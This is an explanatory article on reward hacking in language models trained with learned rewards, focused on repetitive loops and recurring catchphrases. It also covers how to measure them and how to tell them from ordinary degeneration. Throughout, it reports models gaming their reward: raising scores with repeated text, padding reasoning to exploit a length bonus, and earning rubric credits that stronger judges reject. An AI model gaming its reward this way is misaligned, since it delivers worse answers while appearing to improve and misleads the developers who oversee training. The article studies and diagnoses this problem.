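# Repetition as reward hacking in language models trained on learned rewards, and the penalties used against it

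## How training on a learned reward works, and two ways a model can repeat itself

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people like its answers better. A second neural network learns from human comparisons to score any answer, and training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers. The method helped turn raw text predictors into chat assistants, but a well-known side effect is that the score can go up while the answers get worse. Repetition is one of the plainer examples. A model may repeat one sentence until it reaches its length limit, or open most of its answers, on any subject, with the same word. Developers counter both habits with penalties, applied either during training or while the model writes.

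### The policy and the reward model

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and a sampling procedure draws the next token from those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability, so researchers call the language model under training the policy. They write π(y | x) for the probability it gives to a response y after a prompt x. This is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in y.

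Training starts from a model that can only continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes giving Llama 3.1 405B an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The raw model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Supervised fine-tuning fixes most of this. Developers continue the same next-token training on questions paired with good answers, about 10,000 of them in the recipe that OpenAI's InstructGPT made standard in 2022, until the model answers in that format. They then keep a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model, for comparison.

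Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that training a model to imitate text by predicting the next token does not distinguish serious errors, such as making up a fact, from trivial ones, such as picking a different synonym. They showed paid labellers two summaries of the same Reddit post, asked which was better, and collected more than 64,000 such choices. They used these choices to train a reward model, which is a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra output layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number, r.

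The link between the number and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the chance that a judge picks A over B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e to the power r turns this into

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give even odds. A lead of 1 gives A about a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made, by minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

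The score covers the whole response and doesn't show which words raised or lowered it. It is also an estimate learned from noisy data. Labellers in the summary project agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. A more recent reward model, used in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) to score replies in clinical counselling, picked the preferred reply in about 78% of test pairs. That is accurate enough to improve a policy for a while, but the reward model could still make many systematic mistakes.

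### The optimisation step

Once a policy and a reward model are in place, training repeats a cycle. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then computes each response's advantage, which is how much better or worse it did than expected. It raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Baldo and colleagues ran 200 steps, each with 32 prompts and 16 responses per prompt.

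Suppose four answers to one prompt score 3, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 1, so the advantages are +2, 0, −1 and −1. The update makes every token of the first answer more likely in its context, including an opening word that may have had nothing to do with the score. It does not push the second answer's tokens in either direction, and it makes the tokens of the last two answers less likely.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, uses the group's mean score as the expectation. The original version also divides each score's difference from the mean by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a step that Baldo and colleagues leave out. The older algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), uses an additional network to predict the eventual reward at each token, and the advantage is the outcome minus that prediction. Dropping the network saves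 memory but requires more responses per prompt.

Both algorithms cap the size of a step. They divide a token's new probability by its old one, and once the ratio has moved more than a set margin from 1 in the desired direction, they stop the update for that token. With a margin of 0.2, a favoured token's probability can rise by about a fifth of its old value on one batch. The cap applies to each batch separately, so hundreds of small steps can still move the policy far from where it started.

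A second restraint deals with total distance. Stiennon and colleagues trained on this reward, with π_ref for the reference model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The objective is therefore usually summarized as reward minus β times KL. A response that is equally probable under both models incurs no penalty, while one that training has made a thousand times more probable incurs a penalty of about 6.9β. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point, which leaves it less room to raise the score.

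Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the KL penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable. Both reasons apply directly to repetition, and the penalty is the usual safeguard against it, although it doesn't always prevent it.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the reward score while failing to improve, or even worsening, what the score was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), distinguishes the true objective, which nobody can observe, from the proxy that training uses in its place. The proxy is misspecified if it ranks some responses in the wrong order. Hacking occurs when optimisation shifts probability towards responses that do well on the proxy but worse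 on the true objective. The survey traces the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Researchers cannot measure the true objective directly, so they need a stand-in. Baldo and colleagues used outside benchmarks and counted it as hacking when the benchmark score fell while the reward model's score kept rising. In their counselling runs, the reward model's score rose throughout, while the rating on MindEval, a test of mental-health support conversations, peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the last step. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. A policy that hacks its reward does get better at earning the score, but the score is a flawed measure of the true objective.

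A bad answer alone does not show reward hacking. If the reward model gives the answer a low score, the reward is working and the policy is weak at its task, so more training on the same reward should help. If the reward model gives it a high score, more training will produce more answers like it. The same repeated text could occur in either case.

A model can also make real improvements while hacking its reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions. Another language model provided the reward by checking each response against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Every 25 training steps, the researchers had three stronger models re-mark the responses on the criteria for which the checker had newly given credit. In the medical runs, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose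 from 39% to 65% with a weak checker, GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a better one, GPT-OSS-120B.

The rubric also had gaps, which the better checker could not fix. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. A rubric that omits repetition would have this kind of gap.

### Loops and recurring phrases

Suppose someone asks a model how to keep bread fresh, and it replies, "Wrap it in paper. This keeps the crust crisp. This keeps the crust crisp. This keeps the crust crisp", and so on until it reaches the length limit. This repetition within a single response is a loop. A person can spot it in one reading, and a program can detect it by counting how many of the response's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) repeat earlier ones.

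Suppose a second model gets three questions from three different people. On bread, it writes "Picture a lighthouse: loaves keep longest wrapped in paper, somewhere cool"; on the phases of the moon, "Picture a lighthouse: sunlight strikes half the moon, seen from changing angles"; and on leaving a flat, "Picture a lighthouse: your lease ends once written notice reaches the landlord." No word occurs twice within any one answer, so the count of repeated n-grams is zero for each, even with n set to 1. Yet all three open with the same irrelevant image. A phrase like this, which appears in a large share of a model's responses to different prompts, is called a recurring phrase. Someone who sees only one answer will find it slightly fanciful, since the repetition is visible only across several answers.

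In experiments by Baldo and colleagues, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60% during training on the reward model alone. When they trained a story-writing model in the same way, almost all of its stories ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. They note that starting one reply with "Okay" is harmless, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) says the same of a single "little goblin" in an answer from one of its models.

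In the usual training set-up, a reward model receives one prompt and one response, so it can't detect that the last five hundred responses opened in the same way. The group comparison in GRPO doesn't help, because it compares only the responses' scores, not their texts. If all 16 responses to a prompt begin with "Okay" and the reward model adds the same bonus to each, the bonus cancels when the algorithm subtracts the mean, which leaves no pressure to undo the habit. A loop is different because it occurs within one response. The reward model processes all of it, so a high score is a misjudgement of text it received. A penalty on n-grams repeated within a response can therefore catch the bread loop but will miss the lighthouse.

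### Answer checkers and language-model judges

Many training runs now don't use a preference model. In mathematics and programming, a program can compare the final answer with a known solution or run the code against tests. For open-ended tasks, a language model can judge the response, often with a rubric. Wang and colleagues argue that preference models, automatic checks and language-model judges all reduce a complex goal to a much simpler signal, and so give the same score to responses of very different quality. Researchers have reported repetition with all three kinds of reward.

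The "Okay" and "galactic" cases are examples involving preference models. Lambert also lists stock openings such as "Certainly!" among the common signs of over-optimisation in early chat models.

An answer checker alone seems harder to exploit through repetition, since saying something twice cannot make a wrong answer right, but developers often add other terms to the checker's verdict. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to encourage longer reasoning on difficult problems with a reward that penalized long wrong answers less than short ones. With enough training, the model lengthened its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which they had counted as a sign that the model was trying another approach.

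*AdaThink-Med* (2025) describes a more drastic case in medical question answering. Without a penalty on repeated n-grams, a Llama-3.1-8B model filled its 1,024-token budget with loops and averaged 13% accuracy, compared with 57% under standard GRPO training. The paper calls this reward hacking, but such low accuracy could also mean that the policy broke down in training. Qwen-2.5 models did not need the penalty, so the problem evidently depends partly on the starting model.

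The reported increase in repetition can be small when a judge provides the reward. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write stories scored by a judge with a fixed rubric. The model's n-gram repetition score rose from 11.51 to 13.58. Its training reward nearly reached the maximum, but its win rate against the original model levelled off after a few hundred steps.

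*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a sharper example, in which a model learned to write critiques and was rewarded partly for how closely they matched human critiques. Late in training, it began to produce the same critique over and over. The similarity reward rose while the separate reward for outcomes fell. The researchers then changed the prompt used to compute similarity so that it first checks for repeated arguments.

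## Measuring repetition and telling reward hacking from ordinary degeneration

Loops need to be measured within a single response, and recurring phrases across many responses. Neither measurement alone can establish reward hacking, which also requires evidence about how the reward behaved.

### Repetition within one response

The usual measure slides a window of n words along the text, lists every n-gram in the window, and counts how many entries on the list are duplicates:

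distinct-n = different n-grams / all n-grams

rep-n = 1 − distinct-n

The text "the cat sat the cat sat the cat sat" has 9 words and 7 trigrams (runs of three words), of which only 3 are different: "the cat sat", "cat sat the" and "sat the cat". So distinct-3 is 3/7, and rep-3 is 1 − 3/7, or about 0.57. If the loop ran to 900 words, rep-3 would be 1 − 3/898, or about 0.997.

A small n picks up common grammatical phrases such as "of the", which recur in any long text, while a large n picks up only verbatim copying. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025), a study of reward models for mathematical reasoning, reports the larger of rep-2 and rep-3 as a "repeat score". The larger is always rep-2 (0.63 for the cat example), because a text cannot repeat a trigram without repeating the bigrams inside it.

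Rep-n does not show whether the duplicates are scattered or form one block. For that, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, used the longest repeated substring ratio, which is the length of the longest passage that occurs at least twice divided by the length of the response. For the cat text, the ratio is 6/9 if the two copies may overlap and 3/9 if they may not, so a published ratio needs to be reported with the overlap rule.

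Compression ratio, which requires no choice of n, is the size of a text divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip. The program replaces a repeated passage with a short pointer to the earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more and gets a higher ratio. The fixed overhead of the compressed file distorts the ratio for short answers.

An average of any of these scores can hide loops. If 2% of responses loop and score 0.95 while the rest score 0.05, the mean is only 0.07. The share of responses above a threshold is more useful, since users complain about the looping 2%.

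### Repetition across responses

Suppose a model answers 1,000 different questions in 200 words each. Every answer opens with "Picture a lighthouse", and no other trigram occurs twice anywhere. The 198 trigrams within each answer are all different, so rep-3 is zero for every answer, and so is the average.

Pooling the answers hardly helps. Of the 198,000 trigrams in the pool, 999 are repeats of the opening, so the pooled rep-3 is about 0.005. Every answer starts with this phrase, but the figure stays low because the phrase is only one of the 198 trigrams in each answer.

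It is better to measure the share of answers that contain the phrase, which is 100% here, than to count n-grams. This share needs a baseline, since "in the" also appears in most long answers, and human answers to similar questions can provide one. A phrase found in 30% of the model's answers and 0.5% of human ones has a frequency ratio of 60. A phrase found in 90% and 85% has a ratio close to 1 and is ordinary English. An analyst who doesn't know which phrase to look for can compute the ratio for every n-gram and sort the list. Some phrases will be missing from the human sample, which makes the ratio infinite, so it is sensible to add a small constant to both counts and to distrust ratios based on only a few human examples.

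Other measures compare whole responses. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures the share of a text's n-grams that also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each response against the others and averages the results, so a higher value means more shared wording. Embedding similarity compares the meaning of responses. A network such as Sentence-BERT turns each response into a vector, placing texts of similar meaning close together, and the measure is the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors. One minus that average is a common measure of semantic diversity.

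Answers can also have similar content but share few words. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the opening of Franz Kafka's short story "Give It Up", in which a man on his way to the station asks a policeman for directions, and had it write 100 continuations. In 50 of them the policeman tells him to take the second left, and in 18 the second right. Sixteen mention a bakery as a landmark. None of the 100 resembles Kafka's ending, where the policeman tells the man to give it up and turns away. A word count would find the bakery but would probably miss the policeman walking the man to the station, which can be worded in many ways.

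Xu and colleagues then tested which automatic measures match human judgements of this kind of similarity. Four judges decided whether the passages in each of 20 pairs shared a plot element. Compression ratio had a correlation of 0.07 with their judgements, n-gram diversity 0.23, self-BLEU 0.33 and embedding similarity 0.50. GPT-4, given the same question as the judges, reached 0.85. Twenty pairs are too few to rank the middle scores, but the gap between 0.07 and 0.85 is unlikely to be due to chance.

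Counting the responses that contain a phrase is a better way to find catchphrases than using GPT-4 or an embedding. An answer about bread and one about the moon are far apart in meaning even if both mention a lighthouse, so comparing meanings can miss the repetition.

### What distorts the counts

Length is the most serious confound, because longer texts repeat more n-grams. A writer who picks words at random from a vocabulary of 1,000 will use about 95 different words in a 100-word text, which gives a rep-1 of 0.05. In a 1,000-word text, the same writer will use about 632 different words, and rep-1 rises to 0.37 although the writer's habits haven't changed. Training on a learned reward often lengthens responses, so a rise in rep-n may be due only to the added length.

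Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used a correction called expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD). It divides the number of different n-grams by the number that random drawing would produce at the same length:

EAD = different n-grams / ( V · [1 − (1 − 1/V)^C] )

where V is the size of the vocabulary and C the number of n-grams in the text. Both of the random writer's texts score about 1. Real words are far from equally likely, so the correction is only approximate.

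Comparing stretches of equal length is simpler. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) uses only the first 128 or 512 words of each response. For two responses with bigram sets A and B, it computes the Jaccard distance, 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, and averages this over all pairs of correct answers to a question. Two openings with 127 bigrams each, 27 of them shared, are 1 − 27/227 = 0.88 apart. Such a window can miss loops, which tend to start late. In the reward-hacked answers that Zhang and colleagues print, several lines of sensible algebra come before the repetition, so a search for loops should include a window from the end of the response.

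The way a program splits text into units also matters. Take "The cat sat. The cat sat! The cat sat?" If the program splits at spaces and keeps punctuation attached, rep-3 is zero, because "sat.", "sat!" and "sat?" count as different words. With punctuation marks as separate units, rep-3 is 0.20. With punctuation removed, it is 0.57 again. Counting a language model's own tokens can instead raise the measured repetition. A long surname may take up four tokens, so an answer that mentions one person ten times contains 18 repeated token trigrams, even if no three-word sequence repeats.

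Code, tables and mathematics contain legitimate repetition. A table has the same separators in every row, and a derivation copies most of each line into the next. Zhang and colleagues delete code blocks and formulas before counting repetition, which prevents false alarms but can also remove real loops. Xin and colleagues give an example in which a model answering a puzzle about dog walkers wrote an equation whose only solution was zero, which the question ruled out. The model wrote that it would solve the problem step by step again, repeated the same four lines of algebra, got zero, and started over. Deleting the formulas would remove most of that loop and leave only the sentence introducing it.

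A repetition score is hard to interpret without a human score from the same genre. The two scores should also come from the same prompts, because some prompts lead both people and models to obvious plots. Xu and colleagues measured the originality of story plots and found a correlation of 0.48 between the scores of human and GPT-4 stories written to the same prompts. Sampling settings should match too, since a lower temperature concentrates probability on the likeliest tokens. Kirk and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, while a similar study from 2026 used 0.6, so their raw diversity scores are not comparable.

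### How training changes diversity

Kirk and colleagues made the first careful attempt to identify which stage of RLHF reduces variety. They took LLaMA 7B models trained to summarise Reddit posts and compared supervised fine-tuning alone with supervised fine-tuning followed by PPO on a learned reward. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts, then calculated per-input diversity, which is the diversity among the 16 summaries of one post, averaged over posts, and across-input diversity, which is the diversity of a set containing one summary from each post. They measured each kind of diversity using EAD, Sentence-BERT, and a classifier that checks whether sentences contradict or imply one another.

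RLHF sharply reduced per-input diversity in both wording and meaning, though the logic-based measure showed no meaningful difference. Diversity across inputs fell much less, with EAD scores all between 0.80 and 0.90. Kirk and colleagues still took this drop as evidence that RLHF pushes a model towards one style whatever the prompt. The small drop may understate that effect because, as in the lighthouse arithmetic, summaries of different posts share few n-grams anyway and a shared habit barely moves the pooled count.

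Kirk and colleagues also tried best-of-16 sampling, in which the fine-tuned model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks one. The chosen summaries were at least as diverse across inputs as the fine-tuned model's, in both wording and meaning. Some of the loss of diversity must therefore come from training the policy on the reward model's preferences, rather than from the preferences themselves. A larger KL penalty lowered both performance and per-input diversity. On general instructions, they found no meaningful differences, which they attributed to longer outputs and to measures designed for short ones.

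Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, repeated the exercise on Olmo 3, a family of 7-billion-parameter models whose developers released a checkpoint from each training stage. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt across 15 tasks. Semantic diversity fell from 0.32 in the raw model to 0.12 in the finished reasoning model and 0.11 in the finished chat model. They also used the Vendi score, which converts similarities into an effective number of different answers, so that 16 identical answers count as 1 and 16 unrelated ones as 16. The score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8.

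N-gram diversity held steady or rose over the same stages. For stories written by the reasoning model, EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The finished model told similar stories in varied words, so anyone tracking only n-grams would have concluded that training had made it more diverse.

Most of the loss in semantic diversity came before reinforcement learning. In the reasoning model, supervised fine-tuning on answers from just two other models removed 62% of the raw model's diversity. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, removed another 4%, and reinforcement learning restored 4%. In the chat model, the three stages removed 38%, 23% and 5%. Variants that skipped the first two stages and applied reinforcement learning directly to the raw model kept 93%.

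The final stage used answer checkers without a KL penalty, so these figures don't measure the effect of a learned reward. They do show that low diversity in a finished model is poor evidence that its reward is at fault. The earlier stages raised EAD, but reinforcement learning then lowered it on nearly every task, so the study agrees with Kirk and colleagues on wording more than it first appears to.

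Part of the loss of diversity is desirable, because a model that stops making mistakes gives fewer different answers. Karouzos and colleagues therefore recomputed diversity among correct answers only. The share of the drop that remained was 83% on the instruction-following test IFEval, 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on the coding test MBPP, and less than 10% on HumanEval, another coding test.

Narrowing of this kind seems to be common to models from different developers. Xu and colleagues cut stories into short segments and had a model write 20 alternative continuations from each cut. GPT-4 then checked whether the continuations contained the plot of later segments. If p(i, j) is the share of continuations from cut j that echo segment i, the segment's score is

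SG(i) = Σ 0.9^j · (−log p(i, j)) / Σ 0.9^j, summed over the cuts before segment i.

A story segment scores high if a model's continuations rarely echo it, and an echo lowers the score more if the model had seen less of the story. Across 100 stories, human writers scored well above both GPT-4 and LLaMA-3, with a gap of more than 6 points for LLaMA-3. When the researchers scored LLaMA-3's stories against GPT-4's continuations instead of its own, the scores rose by only 0.6 points for television plots and 1.6 for stories from an online forum. The two companies' models were producing much the same plots, which a quirk in one company's reward is unlikely to explain.

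The score also becomes less reliable when it is used as a target. At each step of a new story, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 write 100 candidate segments and kept the one with the highest score. The resulting story matched human originality when tested against 20 continuations per cut. Against 100, which detect rarer echoes, it scored 3.8, 6.4 points below the human story.

### Three curves to compare

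If repetition is reward hacking, reward and repetition should rise together during training while a quality measure not used in training stalls or falls. The runs that Zhang and colleagues describe with older step-level reward models fit this pattern, since repeat scores were close to their maximum and accuracy fell.

If repetition rises while the reward falls, the policy has more likely broken down, for instance because the learning rate was too high.

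Repetition can also be high before the reward has affected the model. Xin and colleagues trained a mathematics model without answer keys, rewarding it for correct formatting and moderate length. They worried that it would pad its answers with repeats to earn the length reward, so they tracked the longest repeated substring. Repetition was high at the very start, mostly because the untrained model repeated the command that draws a box round a final answer. It dropped sharply within 15 training steps and stayed low. The same happened in a second model, which was rewarded for correct answers. As the dog-walking loop shows, individual cases can still occur when average repetition is low, and Xin and colleagues suspect that the length reward encouraged some of them.

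The independent quality measure can detect recurring phrases and lost variety only if the judge reads responses in sets rather than one at a time. In the Olmo study, the finished models' stories beat the raw model's in more than 97% of comparisons, although the effective number of different stories per prompt had dropped from 6.9 to about 2.6. That training helps someone who wants one good story, but not a magazine editor reading hundreds of submissions. Whether the narrowing counts as reward hacking depends on whether variety was part of the true objective.

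When reward and repetition rise together, that still doesn't show that the repetition raised the reward. In the story-writing runs by Motwani and colleagues, which used a fixed rubric, the reward climbed while the win rate stalled, and the policy lost entropy, meaning its token choices became less varied. The judge may have given higher scores to particular phrases, or it may equally have rewarded something else, such as a fashionable style, that narrowed the wording as a side effect.

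### The paired audit

A paired audit tests the link directly. For each prompt, the auditor collects responses with and without the phrase, scores all of them with the training reward, and computes

Δ = average over prompts of (mean reward with the phrase − mean reward without it).

The comparison must be between responses to the same prompt. A reward model learns from choices between such responses, so the difference between its scores for an answer about bread and an answer about the moon has no clear meaning. Training also uses differences within a prompt. Suppose 4 of the 16 responses in a GRPO group open with "Okay" and the reward model adds 0.4 for it. The group mean rises by 0.1, so those four responses gain 0.3 in advantage and the other twelve lose 0.1. This difference in advantage trains the model to open with "Okay" more often, and Δ estimates the 0.4 bonus that causes it.

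OpenAI ran this type of audit on the creature words in its models' answers. The method works best on an early checkpoint, when responses with and without the phrase are both still common, because no comparison is possible once every response contains it.

Sampled answers that open with "Okay" might also be longer or friendlier, and might score higher for that reason. A cleaner test is to delete the phrase, repair the sentence and score the response again. An awkward edit can itself lower the score, so the auditor should also swap in a different opening of the same length as a control. For a loop, the auditor can cut the response after the first copy, then score versions with two, four and eight copies. If the score rises with each added copy, that is very direct evidence that the reward is faulty.

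A positive Δ shows that the reward favours the phrase, but not that the phrase is harmful or that the reward accounts for all of its spread. To measure the reward's share, developers would have to retrain without the bonus and see how common the phrase becomes. A Δ near zero rules out only the reward under test, since the repetition could come from another term in the training signal or from an earlier stage. Sampling the reference model on the same prompts helps to show whether it came from an earlier stage. If the reference model loops or uses the phrase about as often as the trained policy does, the repetition was there before reinforcement learning began.

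## Why language models repeat themselves before any reward is applied

Models that have never received a reward also loop. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) measured this in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, which gave the problem its name. They had GPT-2 Large, which OpenAI had trained only to predict the next token of web pages, continue the openings of 5,000 documents for up to 200 tokens. They counted a text as stuck if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, 73.66% of the continuations got stuck, compared with 0.28% of human texts.

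Beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and looks for the most probable text as a whole, doesn't solve the repetition problem. With 16 candidates, it still got stuck in a loop 28.94% of the time. Wider beams produced fewer loops, largely because the texts were shorter. Sampling from the model's full distribution lowered the figure to 0.22%, but the text made little sense. Sampling from only the 40 most likely tokens at a temperature of 0.7 gave 8.86%.

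The model assigns its own loops a much higher probability than human text. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, was 12.38 for human text and 1.50 for greedy text. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that people avoid stating the obvious, so their writing keeps moving to less predictable words, which greedy decoding can't do because it always picks the most probable one.

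### Each copy makes the next one likelier

Holtzman and colleagues also noticed that the probability of a phrase rises each time it repeats. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this self-reinforcement effect systematically in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles in which only 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, repeated each one 100 times in a row, and recorded the probability the model gave every token in every copy.

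In "I love oranges. I love oranges.", the comparison is between the probability of "oranges" after the first "I love" and its probability after the second. After one earlier copy of a sentence, more than 90% of token probabilities had risen in all three sets. With further copies, the average probability kept rising until it levelled off, as did the share of tokens that were the model's top choice and that greedy decoding would therefore reproduce. Repetition also raised token probabilities in nonsense, such as a sequence beginning "fría backed rounds Manganiello Benzedrine".

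A high ceiling matters because the token probabilities multiply across a sentence. If a sentence has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, the chance of sampling another full copy is about 1 in 1,000. The chance rises to 35% at 0.9 per token and 90% at 0.99. At 0.999, the loop will run for about another 100 copies on average. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) describes this state as a lock, because the chance of escape at each repetition is so small that the model reaches its token limit first. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) repeated the pasting test with a sentence about a cemetery, and the probabilities again climbed quickly to near certainty.

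Repetition reinforced sentences more strongly when they were initially more probable. The probability of real sentences levelled off at a higher value than that of random strings, and after fewer copies. When Xu, Liu and colleagues sorted the Wikipedia sentences into five groups by initial probability, the groups that started higher also reached higher probabilities. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so it produces the kind of sentence that repetition reinforces most.

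The same team then tried to train the effect away. Their method, DITTO, continues training on an equal mixture of ordinary text and sentences pasted over and over until they fill the model's 1,536-token input. For token l of copy n, with P as the model's probability, the loss on the pasted text is

−log( 1 − | P(n, l) − λ · P(n−1, l) | )

The training loss is smallest when each token is λ times as probable as it was in the previous copy, so with λ = 0.5 the probability should halve each time. Under greedy decoding, training with this loss reduced the share of repeated 4-grams from 44.20% to 22.00%, and the share of duplicate sentences from 14.50% to 2.85%. The model also became slightly better at predicting human text, with perplexity falling from 25.68 to 24.33.

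A looser version of the penalty, which only required a repeated token's probability to be no more than λ times its previous value, drove that probability almost to zero after one repeat. Output quality fell from 0.77 to 0.66 on MAUVE, a 0-to-1 score for closeness to human text. Training on pasted sequences of only 150 tokens suppressed short loops, but the probabilities gradually rose again in longer ones. A rival method, unlikelihood training, directly lowers the probability of tokens already in the text. It cut repeated 4-grams to 7.60%, but its continuations often had little to do with the prompt.

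### Where the habit of copying comes from

Language models learn to repeat sentences even though people rarely write the same sentence twice in a row. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, traced this to the small, legitimate repetitions in ordinary writing. An article about army uniforms, for example, will use "generals wore" several times, for different ranks. They sorted the texts in each of five collections by rep-2, split each collection into six parts with equal word counts, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetition, and they amplified the repetition in their training data more than tenfold.

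This correlation could mislead, since repetitive texts may differ from others in subject or format too. The stronger evidence comes from a test on the full collections. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Li and colleagues blocked attention to repeated n-grams during training, at random and 60% of the time, so that the model had to predict without leaning on them. As a control, they blocked the same number of randomly chosen tokens. These are the results for Wikitext-103 with greedy decoding:

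| Training | rep-2 of output | Perplexity on human text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.05% | 21.98 |
| Random tokens blocked | 38.33% | 23.50 |
| Repeated n-grams blocked | 9.78% | 28.26 |
| Human text | 3.56% | – |

Blocking the repeats had a far larger effect than blocking random tokens, including on court opinions and web pages. The rise in perplexity shows that copying is partly useful. Of 300 repeated word pairs that the researchers examined, about half were grammatical and a quarter related to the text's subject. Hiding the earlier occurrence made the model noticeably worse only at predicting the subject words. A text that has just mentioned generals is likely to mention them again, and the model seems to overextend this pattern to whole sentences.

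*Repetition In Repetition Out* treats self-reinforcement as a by-product of the same learning, and argues that rival remedies work because they also stop the model from learning on repeats. This is plausible, but the comparison is imperfect because DITTO reduced repeated 4-grams only from 32.64% to 28.34% in this study, a much weaker effect than its inventors measured on their own model.

Larger models and chat-style training reduce repetition to a degree. In the OPT family, repetition dropped sharply as models grew to 6.7 billion parameters and then leveled off, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a lot. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition, cut its rep-2 from 47.79% to 15.08%. Fine-tuning it on instructions built from the more repetitive Wikipedia text raised the figure to 54.10%, so the instruction format alone was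 evidently not enough to reduce repetition.

### Loops in reasoning models

By the mid-2020s many chat models rarely looped, but looping returned with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave nine open models 60 problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures, and counted a response as looping if some 30-gram occurred at least 20 times.

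Every model looped at low temperature, and the smaller models in each family looped more. At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), the rate was 76% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 49% for the 7-billion version and 37% for the 32-billion version. All three had been distilled, meaning that a smaller student model was trained on text written by a larger teacher. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop as often as the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in learning.

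To see how such errors cause loops, they trained a small model on walks through a graph. Each walk goes from a start point to a hub, where five paths lead off, one of them to the goal. At every point, the training walks move towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3. Jumping back is easy to learn. Picking the right path is hard, and a model that can't tell the paths apart splits the 0.7 evenly, giving each path 0.14. Jumping back, at 0.3, is then the most likely move, so greedy decoding keeps moving between the start and the hub. The trained model reached the goal in 5.48% of greedy runs, whereas guessing a path at random would have reached it in 20%.

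In general, if the useful step has probability 1 − p in the training data and the model confuses it with n alternatives, each gets (1 − p)/n while the easy step keeps p. Pipis and colleagues call the result risk aversion. They found something like it in a real response by OpenThinker3-1.5B to a problem about sorting letters into pairs, where the model kept restating that each pair is in alphabetical order. They cut the response just before its final loop and sampled 50 continuations each from the teacher and the student at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the student's contained a key insight.

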